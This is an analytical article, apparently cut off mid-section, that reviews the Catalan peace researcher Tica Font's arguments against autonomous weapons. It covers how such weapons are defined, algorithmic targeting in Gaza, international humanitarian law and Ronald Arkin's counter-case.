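# Tica Font's articles and interviews against killer robots and military AI

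## Who Tica Font is and where she has written about autonomous weapons

Tica Font Gregori is a Catalan peace researcher who specialises in the defence economy and the arms trade. She co-founded the Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona. Since at least 2019 she has also written and spoken against autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. She argues that no machine should decide whom to kill and that states should ban such weapons by treaty. She addresses readers in Spain and explains the issue with everyday examples such as a washing machine, a translation program or a shepherd with a rifle.

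Font was born in Vall d'Uixó, Castelló, in 1956 and has a physics degree from the University of Valencia, according to *Tica Font*, an April 2026 interview in the newspaper Ara Balears. Earlier in her career, she taught in non-formal education, tutored for Spain's distance university and worked as an environmental technician for the Barcelona provincial council, according to Íñiguez de Heredia's introduction to another interview in *Malos augurios para la paz* (2024). She has been director of the Catalan International Institute for Peace (ICIP) and president of the Catalan federation of peace NGOs. By April 2026 she was president of the Centre Delàs.

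Font's usual subject is military spending. She told Ara Balears that the 27 states of the European Union already spend three times as much on their armed forces as Russia does. She compares a German Leopard tank, at 28 million euros, with a Chinese tank at 2 million, and says that Spain's defence ministry had a budget of 14 billion euros but had spent 33 billion by the end of 2025 through later budget changes. In her writing on autonomous weapons, she uses few figures and makes mostly legal and moral arguments, which rest on a technical premise about what software can and cannot do.

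The institutions around Font came to autonomous weapons through drones. ICIP's magazine devoted its February 2014 issue to military drones, and one text in it argued, for practical reasons, for limiting their use for the time being rather than trying to abolish them as a type of weapon. It said that too little was known about targeted killing by drone, partly because governments kept it secret, and that there were gaps in the law and in accountability, so campaigns should first pursue urgent, narrow aims such as moratoria. In the same year the institute published a research volume on drones and international law, *El arma de moda* ("The fashionable weapon"). Font still cited two of its chapters in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas* (2024), her main text on autonomous weapons. Her demand for a ban does not reverse the 2014 position, because the ban would cover a machine's decision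 to kill but not remotely piloted drones.

### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Font divides its work into five tasks, using the English military terms: finding possible targets (find), picking one (fix), following it (track), deciding to attack (target) and attacking (engage). In conventional systems, soldiers keep control of the two tasks Font calls critical, choosing the target and deciding to attack. No human supervises any of the five tasks in an autonomous weapon.

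An autonomous weapon's sensors register what is around it, and software checks this against a "target profile", such as the shape of a vehicle or a description of a certain sort of person. If the two match, the weapon attacks. The vehicle or person therefore triggers the attack, and whoever switched the weapon on does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or exactly where and when. Font also requires that the weapon's decisions come from a neural network trained on data, which is how she distinguishes autonomous weapons from automatic ones such as missile defences.

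Font describes loitering munitions, the so-called kamikaze drones that circle over an area until a target appears, as a kind of autonomous weapon already in limited use. But she also says that a human operator stays involved throughout and makes the decision to attack, and a weapon used that way does not meet her definition. Her colleague Pere Brunet drew a distinction that clears this up in *Componentes tecnológicos de la nueva militarización* (2022). A weapon has "constructive autonomy" if its makers built it to be able to attack by itself, and "autonomy of use" if the people who deploy it let it do so. Brunet's example is the Israeli Harop drone, which can run in a controlled or an autonomous mode depending on the software its users activate.

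Brunet also describes the steps between a piloted drone and an autonomous one:

- With a remotely controlled drone, an operator chooses the target and orders the attack, though the drone may follow the target automatically once the operator has identified it.
- A semi-autonomous drone works from a list of potential targets and proposes an attack. The operator has a limited time to accept or refuse.
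- An autonomous drone attacks without consulting anyone.

Loitering drones and swarms of small, coordinated drones can fall at any of these levels. The middle level is awkward for a campaign that asks for a human decision, because a human does decide. Brunet points out that people tend to follow a machine's suggestions without checking whether they are plausible, which is known as automation bias.

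Font is cautious about whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon. In *Tica Font*, an interview with Xarxanet, a Catalan news site for non-profit organisations, she says that development is under way and that prototypes exist. She would "almost assure" the interviewer that autonomous armed drones had flown in Ukraine, but adds that she has no fieldwork on it. The digital-rights group TEDIC says outright in *The automation of warfare through Killer Robots* (2025) that such systems already exist.

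### Stop Killer Robots and the Centre Delàs

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of organisations, launched in London in 2013, that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. A Spanish-language study guide, TEDIC's *Armas Autónomas Letales y su prohibición* (2022), argues that it is unacceptable for a robot to make life-or-death decisions by itself because this endangers innocent people and offends human dignity. According to the guide, a ban has supporters in government, civil society and universities in more than 68 countries. Font told Xarxanet that nobody is saying there can't be armed drones, but that a human should always press the button. In her Papeles article, she asks for a legally binding instrument prohibiting both the development and the use of autonomous weapons. This goes further than requiring a human to press the button, since a ban on development would apply to laboratories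 and companies well before any weapon was used.

The Centre Delàs is the coalition's member in Barcelona. Font told Xarxanet that it takes part in the international debates and that, within Spain, it aims to make autonomous weapons an issue on which the public has to take a position. It campaigns in universities, above all in law and computer engineering faculties, which suits an argument about both the law of war and algorithms. It also holds sessions with some members of the parliamentary defence committee and tries to keep in touch with the Spanish ambassador who handles the international talks, so that the ambassador knows there is opposition in Spanish society.

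Public awareness comes first in this plan because, Font says, governments follow opinion polls and have no reason to act on an issue that does not move people. She doesn't claim much success. She thinks society is unaware of the problem and that a fascination with technology, especially among the young, makes it harder to think about. She doesn't mention any party or minister that the centre has won over.

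The centre runs several campaigns, including one against autonomous weapons. It also belongs to an international network against explosive weapons. Its report no. 57, *La necessitat i la possibilitat de prohibir les armes explosives*, by Farrés, Brunet and colleagues, came out of a project that addressed explosive, nuclear and autonomous weapons together, with money from the town council of Sant Cugat del Vallès.

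### Her texts in order of date

Font's writing and interviews on the subject run from 2019 to 2024. Some texts deal with autonomous weapons throughout, while others only touch on them.

- 2019: *Nuevas armas contra la ética y las personas* ("New weapons against ethics and people"), a research report in Spanish on armed and autonomous drones, no. 39 in the Centre Delàs series. Font wrote it with Pere Brunet, Xavi Mojal and Joaquín Rodríguez. Font later cites it for the claim that autonomous weapons, unlike automatic defences, could operate outside narrow limits of space and time and could learn to adapt to changing surroundings. Brunet cites it for the view, which it takes from the activist Medea Benjamin, that an operator who sees people only through a distant video camera has a weaker sense of the harm an attack will do them.
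- 18 February 2020: an opinion piece for the Spanish newspaper Público, which Font wrote alone. A Brazilian site republished it in Portuguese the next day. Font (2020) starts from the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and calls this way of fighting "low cost" war, in which soldiers will not die but civilians may. Weapons with artificial intelligence, she concludes, will force people to redefine war, weapons and what is left of the Geneva Convention, though not the word "victim".
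- 2021: *Robots asesinos. 18 preguntas y respuestas* ("Killer robots: 18 questions and answers"), a booklet in Spanish by Brunet, Font and Rodríguez. Stop Killer Robots, the Centre Delàs and the Autonomous University of Barcelona published it together. Brunet recommends it to readers who want to know more about artificial intelligence, its military uses and the ethical problems they raise.
- Spring 2022: Font (2022), in *Guerra y armas, dos conceptos cada vez más difusos*, an article in Spanish, written alone, for no. 157 of the journal Papeles. It is mainly about hybrid war and cyberattacks. One paragraph says that artificial intelligence may change how states intervene in conflicts and how society sees those interventions, and that humans may lose their central place in war.
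- Probably November 2023: the Xarxanet interview, which also exists in English. The page has no date, but the file name of its photograph, as listed by Xarxanet, contains the date 7 November 2023, and Font speaks of "these ten years" of debate, which would fit a count from the campaign's launch in 2013. The interview was online by May 2024. Its main claim is in the headline: technology cannot decide who lives and who dies.
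- Winter 2023/24: *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, twelve pages in Spanish in no. 164 of Papeles, written alone. Font argues that autonomous weapons cannot meet the requirements of international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars may be fought, and so ought to be illegal.
- February 2024: the interview with Íñiguez de Heredia in the Spanish academic journal Relaciones Internacionales. Artificial intelligence comes up as part of the rivalry between the United States and China, which in Font's account pushes governments to put money into new kinds of weapon.

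The Público piece should be used carefully as evidence of Font's views on autonomy, because every killing in it followed a human decision. The American president authorised the strike on Soleimani, and operators supervised the drone from a distance until someone pressed the button. Font also discusses the airliner with 176 people on board that Iranian air defences shot down days later. Iran's president said that the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile. Font uses the two cases to argue against remote war and the secrecy over its victims, and they support that argument well. They also show that human control doesn't rule out a terrible mistake, which is a problem for anyone who rests the whole case against autonomous weapons on keeping a human in control. Her objection to remote war is older and broader than her objection to machines that choose targets.

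### What she wrote alone and what she shares with her co-authors

Font wrote the Público piece and the two Papeles articles alone. She wrote the report and the booklet with people who have other kinds of expertise. Rodríguez teaches law at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, belongs to Stop Killer Robots and has been a delegate at the United Nations talks, according to *Ante el abismo de la inteligencia Artificial*. Brunet is a retired professor of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and a researcher at the Centre Delàs. He has continued to write about military robots, including in *Els sistemes tecnològics a les guerres i als conflictes actuals*.

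Even in the articles Font signed alone, it is hard to separate her own work from the group's. In 2022 Papeles printed her article and Brunet's one after the other, and both contain nearly the same passage on how modern conflicts combine ordinary combat with cyberattacks, economic pressure and manipulation of social networks. Brunet credits the passage to the 2019 report, while Font gives no reference. The technical core of her 2024 article also resembles Brunet's work. She concludes that military systems with artificial intelligence have a "guaranteed" and significant probability of error. Brunet had used almost the same words two years earlier, and he may have taken them from their joint booklet. Her conclusion also uses his term "constructive autonomy" without defining it.

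None of this counts against her, since colleagues who have written two texts together will naturally share phrases. But agreement between Font and Brunet on how reliable the software is should not count as two independent opinions. A reader can safely treat the everyday comparisons as Font's own, since the washing machine is in her interview and the armed child is in the article she wrote alone.

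Her fullest statements against autonomous weapons, the Xarxanet interview and the second Papeles article, date from the months around the turn of 2024. Her judgements in them about the limits of artificial intelligence apply to the systems of that time, except where she says a limit is permanent. Her April 2026 interview with Ara Balears is about European rearmament, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and neither she nor the interviewer mentions artificial intelligence.

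## Automatic and autonomous weapons: the washing machine and the translation program

Font begins her technical argument by comparing what she calls automatic weapons to a washing machine. The machine runs through steps that its makers fixed in advance and, as she told Xarxanet, does not decide whether to spin the laundry. She sees missile defences as automatic too. Radars and computers detect an incoming missile, and the system fires once the missile is closer than a set distance. Nobody gives an order, because there is no time to consult anyone.

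According to Font, the algorithms of automatic weapons follow mathematical equations or physics, and their errors come from misuse or human mistakes. Because the rules are fixed, engineers can always identify which parameter failed and correct it. If a battery wastes its rockets on missiles that were going to fall into the sea, for instance, they can find and change the rule that predicts where a missile will land.

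A learned system has no such rule to look up. Its makers use large computers and huge amounts of data to train a neural network, adjusting its parameters, which Font numbers in the hundreds of millions. They then install the network in a much more modest device. In Brunet's example, the network receives images and proposes which people in them could be suspects. When it gets something wrong, nobody can say which "neuron" or group of neurons failed, so people call these systems black boxes. If a network mistakes a tractor for a tank, engineers can retrain it with more pictures of tractors, which may make the mistake rarer, but they can't correct the line of code that caused it. Font concludes that error is intrinsic to learned systems and that their reliability is limited.

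The two kinds of software differ less than the washing machine example suggests. Many modern machines detect an unbalanced load and cancel the spin, so in a plain sense they do decide whether to spin the laundry, although by a fixed rule. A fixed rule can also give the wrong result when the software works exactly as written. Font says that border sentry guns usually tell a human from an animal by height, body shape or speed, and someone crawling under a fence might fail that test. She also says that these algorithms have no parameters to adjust, a few lines before saying that one can always find the parameter that failed. She probably means that the parameters aren't set by training, since someone still has to choose the height and the speed.

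Conventional weapons also have a built-in error rate. *Science without a conscience. Technology at war's service* (Brunet, 2025) reports that half of the laser-guided bombs aimed at the same point land within a circle whose radius is usually between 6 and 30 metres. A commander can plan for this error in where a bomb lands, but a learned system can mistake the wrong person or object for a target, and its test results may poorly predict how often it will do so in a village that looks nothing like the training data.

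### The translation program

Font's example of a learned system is Google's translation program. It saves time, but everyone knows it makes mistakes, so the user reads the result through. In her Papeles article, Font adds that the user takes responsibility for the final text. With an autonomous weapon, by definition, nobody reviews the output, and mistakes can kill civilians.

The comparison separates the quality of the software from the way people use it. The same translation program is harmless when someone checks a letter before sending it and dangerous when a hospital prints its output on medicine labels without checking it. The example is dated, because machine translation has improved since Font gave the interview and plenty of people now read translated pages without checking them. It also assumes that the user can check the translation. A reader who knows only one of the two languages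 can tell whether the text is fluent but not whether it is right.

Font also compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. People know that a fault in such a car could kill someone by accident. With a weapon, she says, they have to ask whether the error is acceptable, and then whether to let a system decide, unsupervised, on an action that will kill people. A car's makers never want it to kill anyone, but an autonomous weapon kills people even when it works perfectly, so fixing its faults doesn't remove the objection to letting it decide.

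### The five tasks, with and without an operator

The two tasks that Font calls critical are "fix", choosing the target and therefore who may die, and "target", deciding whether to attack. A machine can search an area, follow a vehicle or steer a warhead without making either decision.

A loitering munition shows the difference. Suppose an army sends one to look for lorries that carry rocket launchers.

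| Task | With an operator | Without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The drone sends back pictures of the lorries in the area. | Software compares every vehicle with a stored profile of a rocket launcher. |
| Fix | The operator studies the pictures and picks one lorry. | Software picks the vehicle that best matches the profile. |
| Track | The drone follows the lorry automatically. | The drone follows the lorry automatically. |
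| Target | The operator orders the attack, or calls it off because children have gathered round the lorry. | Software starts the attack once the match is close enough. |
| Engage | The drone dives and explodes. | The drone dives and explodes. |

The same drone can appear in both columns, as the Israeli Harop does. Someone watching from the ground could not tell which kind of attack had taken place, so any ban will be hard to verify.

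Font told Xarxanet that when a weapon has no operator, the only human control left is to design the system and enter the possible targets. That control limits a drone that hunts for warships over open sea for twenty minutes much more than one that hunts for "armed men" over a town for two days, which could hit almost anyone.

Manufacturers also automate the tasks one at a time. *Ucrania ve nacer la era de los robots asesinos impulsados por IA*, a summary of developments in Ukraine by the Mexican university institute IIEc-UNAM, describes a DevDroid gun that can lock onto targets automatically at up to 1,000 metres. The company was also working on automatic aiming at moving targets. A gun that does both performs most of the tasks itself, and whether it counts as autonomous depends on whether a person or the gun fires.

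### Sentry guns, landmines and where to draw the line

Font classifies weapons by how engineers built their software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose May 2021 position she cites, classifies them by what they do. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, whether or not it uses a neural network. Sharkey and Brehm use the same test in *Quan perdem el control de la nostra humanitat*, an article for the magazine of the peace institute Font once directed, as does the international lawyer López-Jacoiste (2024) in *Las nuevas tecnologías emergentes y los conflictos armados*.

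Font herself used this functional definition to describe "lethal autonomous robots" in *Nuevas formas de guerra y de control de la población* (2014), an article mostly about surveillance, private military companies and drones. Her Papeles article contains nearly the same wording, one page after she distinguishes automatic from autonomous weapons by their software.

The two tests give different results for a border sentry gun. Font describes turrets that South Korea and Israel use, with sensors and radars connected to a computer. The turret detects an approaching person or vehicle, gives a warning and fires if the intruder does not turn back. It can do this without a human order. Font classes it as automatic because its rules are fixed, but it may well be autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Her own list of tasks also supports calling it autonomous, since an unsupervised gun finds, selects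 and tracks the intruder, decides to fire and fires. Font also says that the operator has a limited time to stop an automatic weapon and no time to stop an autonomous one. But this difference does not depend on the type of software, because engineers can add a stop button to a weapon with a neural network or leave it off a sentry gun.

Landmines are an even harder case for her. In *La necesidad de prohibir (o, al menos, regular) los robots asesinos*, the constitutional lawyer Flores Giménez (2024) counts anti-personnel mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine follows an exact rule: pressure sets off the charge. It contains no learned software and doesn't fail in unexplained ways. Most states have still banned it, because it cannot tell a soldier from a child. Font lists mines among the weapons that treaties already prohibit. So software that engineers can fully explain may still be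 unacceptable in a weapon.

A treaty that banned only weapons with learned software would let states keep sentry guns that shoot people without an order. It would also be easy to evade. A manufacturer could use a neural network to recognise targets, add a fixed rule such as "fire if the match is above 90 per cent", and argue that the rule makes the decision. To check this claim, inspectors would have to read code that armies keep secret.

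A ban by function avoids those problems. Without exceptions, though, it would also cover missile defences, which Font describes without objection and which many governments would refuse to give up. The drafters could treat weapons that fire at missiles separately from weapons that fire at people. Defining weapons by function also fits Font's conclusion better than her own definition does. She objects to a machine deciding whom to kill, and it makes no difference to the victim whether a programmer wrote the rule or a network learned it. Her point about software is still a reason to expect weapons with learned rules to be less predictable, and so to regulate them more strictly.

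### When a human approves the machine's list

In algorithmic targeting, software proposes or ranks people or places to attack, and a human formally approves the strike. The best-known case is Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine (2024) published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender, with testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender played a central part in the bombing, especially early in the war, and that the army treated its results "as if it were a human decision".

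Lavender used personal data and online activity to score most of Gaza's more than two million inhabitants on how likely they were to be fighters. The officers said it listed up to 37,000 men as suspected militants. A related system, Gospel, marked suspicious buildings, and a program called Where's Daddy sent an alert when a listed man entered his home, so that the army could bomb the house. Abraham's sources said that human review took no more than about twenty seconds per case. They also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, marking people who had weak links to armed groups or none. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

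If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 men were on the list by mistake. At twenty seconds a name, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The evidence on later uses is thinner. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, from internal documents, data and interviews, that the Israeli army had increased its use of technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The Brazilian site IHU Unisinos (2025) called this the first concrete evidence that the army was using commercial AI models to commit massacres, a much stronger claim than the AP's. An opinion column in El Periódico (March 2026) asserted that Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, had guided the missiles that killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. Missiles normally have their own guidance systems, so Claude, if it was involved, more likely helped with planning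 or choosing targets. The dispute between Anthropic and the American government is better documented. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (The Next Web, October 2026).

A human check is less useful than it seems if automation bias leads the person to accept whatever the machine proposes. Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, attributes the bias to a belief that AI is better at analysis than people are, which makes them more likely to overlook the AI's anomalies. Ximena Molinero Martínez reports Zhou's view in the yearbook of CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre on international affairs, and adds that an army that relies on such systems may lose the skill to do the work itself.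 She also warns that errors will increase if a person has only twenty seconds to judge a target. An army could fix the time limit by giving its officers an hour, but the bias and the loss of skill would remain.

Brunet wrote in a 2025 article that automation bias contributed to the enormous number of civilian deaths in Gaza. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. People with automation bias trust a machine too much because they don't notice its mistakes, whereas the army, according to Abraham's sources, knew the error rate and went ahead. Brunet quotes one intelligence officer as saying, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". That officer was weighing the cost of the bombs against the importance of the target, and a better-informed officer might have approved the same strikes.

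Font's two main texts on autonomous weapons came out before the Lavender investigation and mention neither Lavender nor Gospel, so readers have to infer from her general position whether this kind of approval would satisfy her demand that a human press the button. The procedure meets the literal demand, because an officer approved the strike. But she told Xarxanet that the person at the button should be "making the decision of whether to shoot or not", and someone who confirms a name in twenty seconds because the software proposed it is hardly making that decision.

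Her other arguments also count against the procedure. She accepts that a system may list possible targets, which belongs to the "find" stage. But if officers then approve almost every name, the software has in practice also chosen the targets, which is one of her two critical tasks. Like the reader who knows only one language, the officer cannot check the result, because a score of 90 out of 100 doesn't show whether the man is a fighter or a fighter's cousin. A decade earlier, in her 2014 article on drones, Font had already written that the operator's decision to press the button depends on how quickly computers process the information.

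Yet Lavender falls outside her definition of an autonomous weapon because people took part in the attack, so a treaty built on that definition would not restrict it. Brunet's 2025 article draws a more useful distinction between systems that people use to analyse and deliberate ("in the loop") and systems where they only have to approve an attack ("on the loop"). It puts Lavender and Gospel in the second group. A treaty that used this distinction would need to define deliberation. It could require, for example, that the officer see the evidence behind a score and have time to question it.

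### If the software makes fewer errors

Progress in AI would weaken Font's argument from error more than her other arguments. If Lavender's error rate fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a list of 37,000 names would contain 370 mistakes instead of 3,700. If the software made fewer mistakes than the officers it replaced, the argument would even favour the machine. Soldiers also make mistakes, so the fact that software will always make some is not enough to rule it out. Greater accuracy would do less to answer the black-box objection, because it would not make a network's remaining mistakes any easier to explain. That objection weakens only if engineers also learn to trace those mistakes to their causes.

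Automation bias probably gets worse as the software improves. An officer who has seen 99 correct proposals in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. Commanders may also approve far more strikes once they trust the system, so the number of people it wrongly marks as targets could rise even as its error rate falls.

Font's objection to letting a machine decide applies equally to a weapon that never picks the wrong person. The washing machine can't support this objection, because that comparison is only about reliability. The translation program supports it a little, since Font's point there is partly that a person reads the text and takes responsibility for it.

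## The armed shepherd and the child with a gun: law, conscience and dehumanised killing

To show why autonomous weapons would break the law of war, Font asks whether software could tell a Pashtun shepherd with a Kalashnikov from a Taliban fighter with the same rifle. The fighter is a lawful target, but the shepherd is still a civilian even though he carries a rifle. Font mentions that the law could be changed to suit the technology, but she judges the weapons by existing law, using the principles of distinction, proportionality and responsibility.

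### Distinction and the reading of intentions

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A weapon that attacked anyone matching the profile "man with a rifle" would kill both the shepherd and the fighter. Font adds other pairs that look alike, such as a hunter and a combatant, or a security guard and a civilian who has joined the fighting. The software would also have to recognise combatants who are out of the fight because they are wounded, have surrendered or are prisoners. She thinks this requires understanding intentions, for instance to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy. She told Xarxanet that computers would have to decipher emotions, which she called "impossible as of now".

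The law demands less than this. A civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, for example by firing a mortar, and a fighter who surrenders has to show it clearly, such as by raising his hands. Both tests concern what people do rather than what they feel. Soldiers also have to guess at intentions from what they can see, often in a hurry and from hundreds of metres away. But interpreting what people do takes knowledge of the place. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and a soldier who has spent months in the valley may know that farmers there water their fields after dark.

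The shepherd is also an easier case than he seems, because the law requires an attacker to treat someone as a civilian if his status is in doubt. A machine could follow this rule by not firing when a rifle was the only evidence that someone was a fighter. It would spare the shepherd and let some Taliban fighters go. The example is therefore a strong objection to a weapon that attacks armed men on sight, but a much weaker one to a cautious weapon. However, a cautious weapon would hardly ever fire in a district where most men own rifles, and an army might not think it worth buying.

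### Proportionality as a value judgement

Even when the target is lawful, an attack is illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a house where a family of five lives. Software can use the size of the warhead and the thickness of the walls to estimate how many of them would die. The value of destroying the launcher is harder to estimate, because it depends on the enemy's plans and the commander's. A program could compare the two using a rule such as "attack only if H is less than k times A", where H is the expected harm and A the expected advantage, but a person would have to choose k.

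Font argues that nobody can agree on such a number. Citing the legal scholar Markus Wagner's 2014 work on the "dehumanization" of humanitarian law, she says the balance depends on the values of whoever does the calculation. Courts and lawyers rely on ideas such as common sense and good faith. In the article she leaves open how far programmers could translate these into algorithms, but in the Xarxanet interview she says that a computer cannot make such judgements.

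If the judgement is as subjective as Font says, it is hard to show that a machine gets it wrong. Two honest commanders may disagree about the launcher, and a program's answer could fall between theirs. A human could also make the value judgement by setting k before the weapon leaves, but would then be judging an attack without knowing anything about it. An official who sets k in March can't account for the launcher having no rockets left by June, or for peace talks having begun. Users have to decide more in advance when a weapon operates alone for longer.

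Font doesn't make this point, partly because she blurs the timing of the test. She says that commanders must assess the harm before an attack, but then describes the test as comparing the harm done with the advantage gained. The law judges commanders by what they could expect beforehand. An officer who doesn't know what a weapon will hit, or where and when, has very little basis for an expectation.

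She also leaves out the duty to take feasible precautions before an attack, which would support her argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which covers the use of AI in defence, lists this duty alongside distinction and proportionality. The duty includes calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is civilian. If nobody can stop an autonomous weapon after launch, as Font says, the software has to detect the mistake itself.

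### Who is responsible when a school is hit

After an unlawful attack, investigators usually look at the person who fired and the commander who gave the order. Font asks who will explain why an autonomous weapon attacked a market or a school. A court cannot try the weapon. "What punishment do you give to a machine?" she asked Xarxanet. "Send it to a recycling point?" She considers the programmer, the manufacturer, the officer in charge and the politician, and adds that the user might be a private company. The officer would be considered first, but an officer who did not activate the weapon, or did not know the intentions of the person it killed, could hardly be guilty. In her view, officers go unpunished unless someone can prove that they were reckless, and the victims then lose their rights to truth, justice and reparation.

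Philosophers know a version of this argument as Robert Sparrow's responsibility trilemma, which holds that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for what the machine chose to do, and pointless to blame the machine. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call it the most important argument against killer robots, but deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. In criminal law, the difficulty is that most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which a machine lacks. *Warfare* (2026) points out that a human operator still decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool.

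That answer works well when an officer sends a weapon designed for tank battles into a crowded town, because a court can judge that reckless decision like any other. It works badly if the weapon passed its tests, the officer used it as instructed and it still destroyed a school. *El uso de las armas autónomas* asks whether such weapons create a zone of criminal impunity, because learning software can change its behaviour in ways that neither programmer nor operator can predict. But a soldier who shells a school after an honest and reasonable mistake commits no crime either. Autonomous weapons would probably make such cases more common, since more people would die without anyone having decided to attack that particular target.

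Font's argument about error also weakens her argument about impunity. An officer who knows that these systems are bound to make mistakes and launches one anyway cannot claim that the deaths were unforeseeable. Matar Khalil argues similarly in *From algorithmic risk to irreversible harm* that once people have identified a foreseeable risk in an algorithm, they have a legal duty to prevent it from turning into harm. To avoid a gap in responsibility, a state could name one officer to answer for each launch. It could also compensate the victims without proving anyone's guilt. This would give them reparation and, if the state opened the weapon's records, some of the truth, but not a trial.

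### From the three principles to a ban

Font concludes that if these weapons cannot meet the three principles, they are indiscriminate and ought to be illegal. She relies on Rule 71 in the Red Cross's list of customary law, which forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

Only her argument about distinction leads to that conclusion. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot aim it at a specific military target. A commander can use an ordinary bomb disproportionately, and courts can fail to punish someone who used a rifle, but neither weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Even the argument about distinction depends on where armies use the weapon, because software that confuses shepherds with fighters cannot make that mistake over open sea. Font's argument therefore supports a ban on using autonomous weapons among civilians better than it supports a ban everywhere, unless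 she adds an objection that doesn't depend on mistakes.

### The child with a gun

Font writes that an autonomous weapon might decide to shoot a child who is holding a gun. The decision could be lawful, because the child was armed, but still unethical. A soldier in the same position may think of his own child, realise that he need not kill this one and look for another solution, such as capture. Font's objection therefore applies even when the weapon identifies its target correctly.

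She infers that compassion, pity, empathy and intuition are safeguards against atrocity, and that killing is easier without emotions. A human being can also feel guilt after killing. She claims only that soldiers can show mercy, not that they always do.

An engineer might reply that mercy can be programmed too. Software that never fired at anyone who looked younger than fifteen would spare every child it recognised, including those whom a frightened soldier would have shot. It could also wait, because the child's gun endangers the soldier's life but only the machine's hardware. But an enemy who learned of the rule would have a reason to arm more children. The rule would also cover only the people its programmers had thought of, whereas a soldier may decide not to shoot a man asleep beside his rifle, although no regulation tells him to spare sleeping enemies. And a flying weapon cannot take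 a child prisoner, so the solution that Font recommends needs people on the ground.

### The case for weapons without emotions

Font reports the opposing view fairly but does not say who holds it. Its defenders say that people under heat, fear, anger or a desire for revenge behave at their worst, and commit rape and torture in war. They argue that robots could comply with the law better than soldiers because robots have no such feelings, have no need to protect themselves, and process more information faster.

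The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case of this kind in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He wrote that he did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle but was convinced that they could be more ethical than soldiers. A robot does not have to shoot first when it is unsure of a target, because its commander can risk losing it. It can have better sensors than human eyes and combine data from many sources. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress accept only information that fits what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988. He adds that robots working beside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes, and that the robots' presence alone might prevent some.

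He supports this with a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq:

- About 10 per cent said that they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary.
- Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.
- Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information.
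- 45 per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

*Warfare* describes the last finding as the share who "would not report" a comrade. This overstates the finding, because someone who did not agree may have been undecided. The survey also found that soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, which supports Arkin's claim that emotions do harm.

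Arkin goes further in a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He argues that there may be a moral duty to use robots if they can eventually follow the law better than people. He compares this with the view of the campaign group Human Rights Watch that armies should use precision-guided weapons when they bomb cities. He answers the objection that war is an inherently human activity by saying that atrocities are inherently human too.

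Arkin's evidence is much stronger on the failings of soldiers than on the merits of robots. His laboratory had only a prototype, tested in simulation, and he lists recognising civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters among the unsolved problems. He expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations for which engineers had prepared the machine. In a later exchange he gave clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas as examples, all very different from the case of the shepherd in an Afghan valley.

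Font says the defenders of autonomous weapons want no limits on their development, but in the later essay Arkin supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards and said he was not averse to an outright ban. He and Font disagree mainly about what should happen if the technology meets those standards.

### Font's reply

Font concedes that robots would not rape, torture or deliberately harm civilians unless someone programmed them to. She replies that some emotions hold people back from killing, and that replacing soldiers with robots removes pity from the battlefield as well as anger.

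Arkin's own article cites S. L. A. Marshall's interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Arkin presents the figure as an example of how hard it is to turn people into fighters. It also supports Font's argument, because it suggests that many people are reluctant to kill even when killing is lawful, a reluctance machines would not share. But historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at the number, so it is weak evidence.

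Neither side has shown whether emotions prevent more atrocities than they cause. The attachment that makes a soldier think of his own child can also make him avenge a dead friend. The survey of troops in Iraq linked losing a team member to more ethical violations, but it did not count the killings that soldiers decided against, which leave few traces.

Conscience matters most when an order is criminal, because a massacre requires willing soldiers and some may refuse. Font doubts that autonomous weapons could tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. Engineers could perhaps build a robot that refused illegal orders, but Arkin acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to give robots that right. His case for emotionless weapons is therefore strongest for crimes that soldiers commit against their commanders' wishes. A government that wanted a massacre would have fewer people to persuade if it had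 autonomous weapons, a danger Font allows for with the phrase "unless someone programmed them to".

### If the machine distinguishes better than soldiers do

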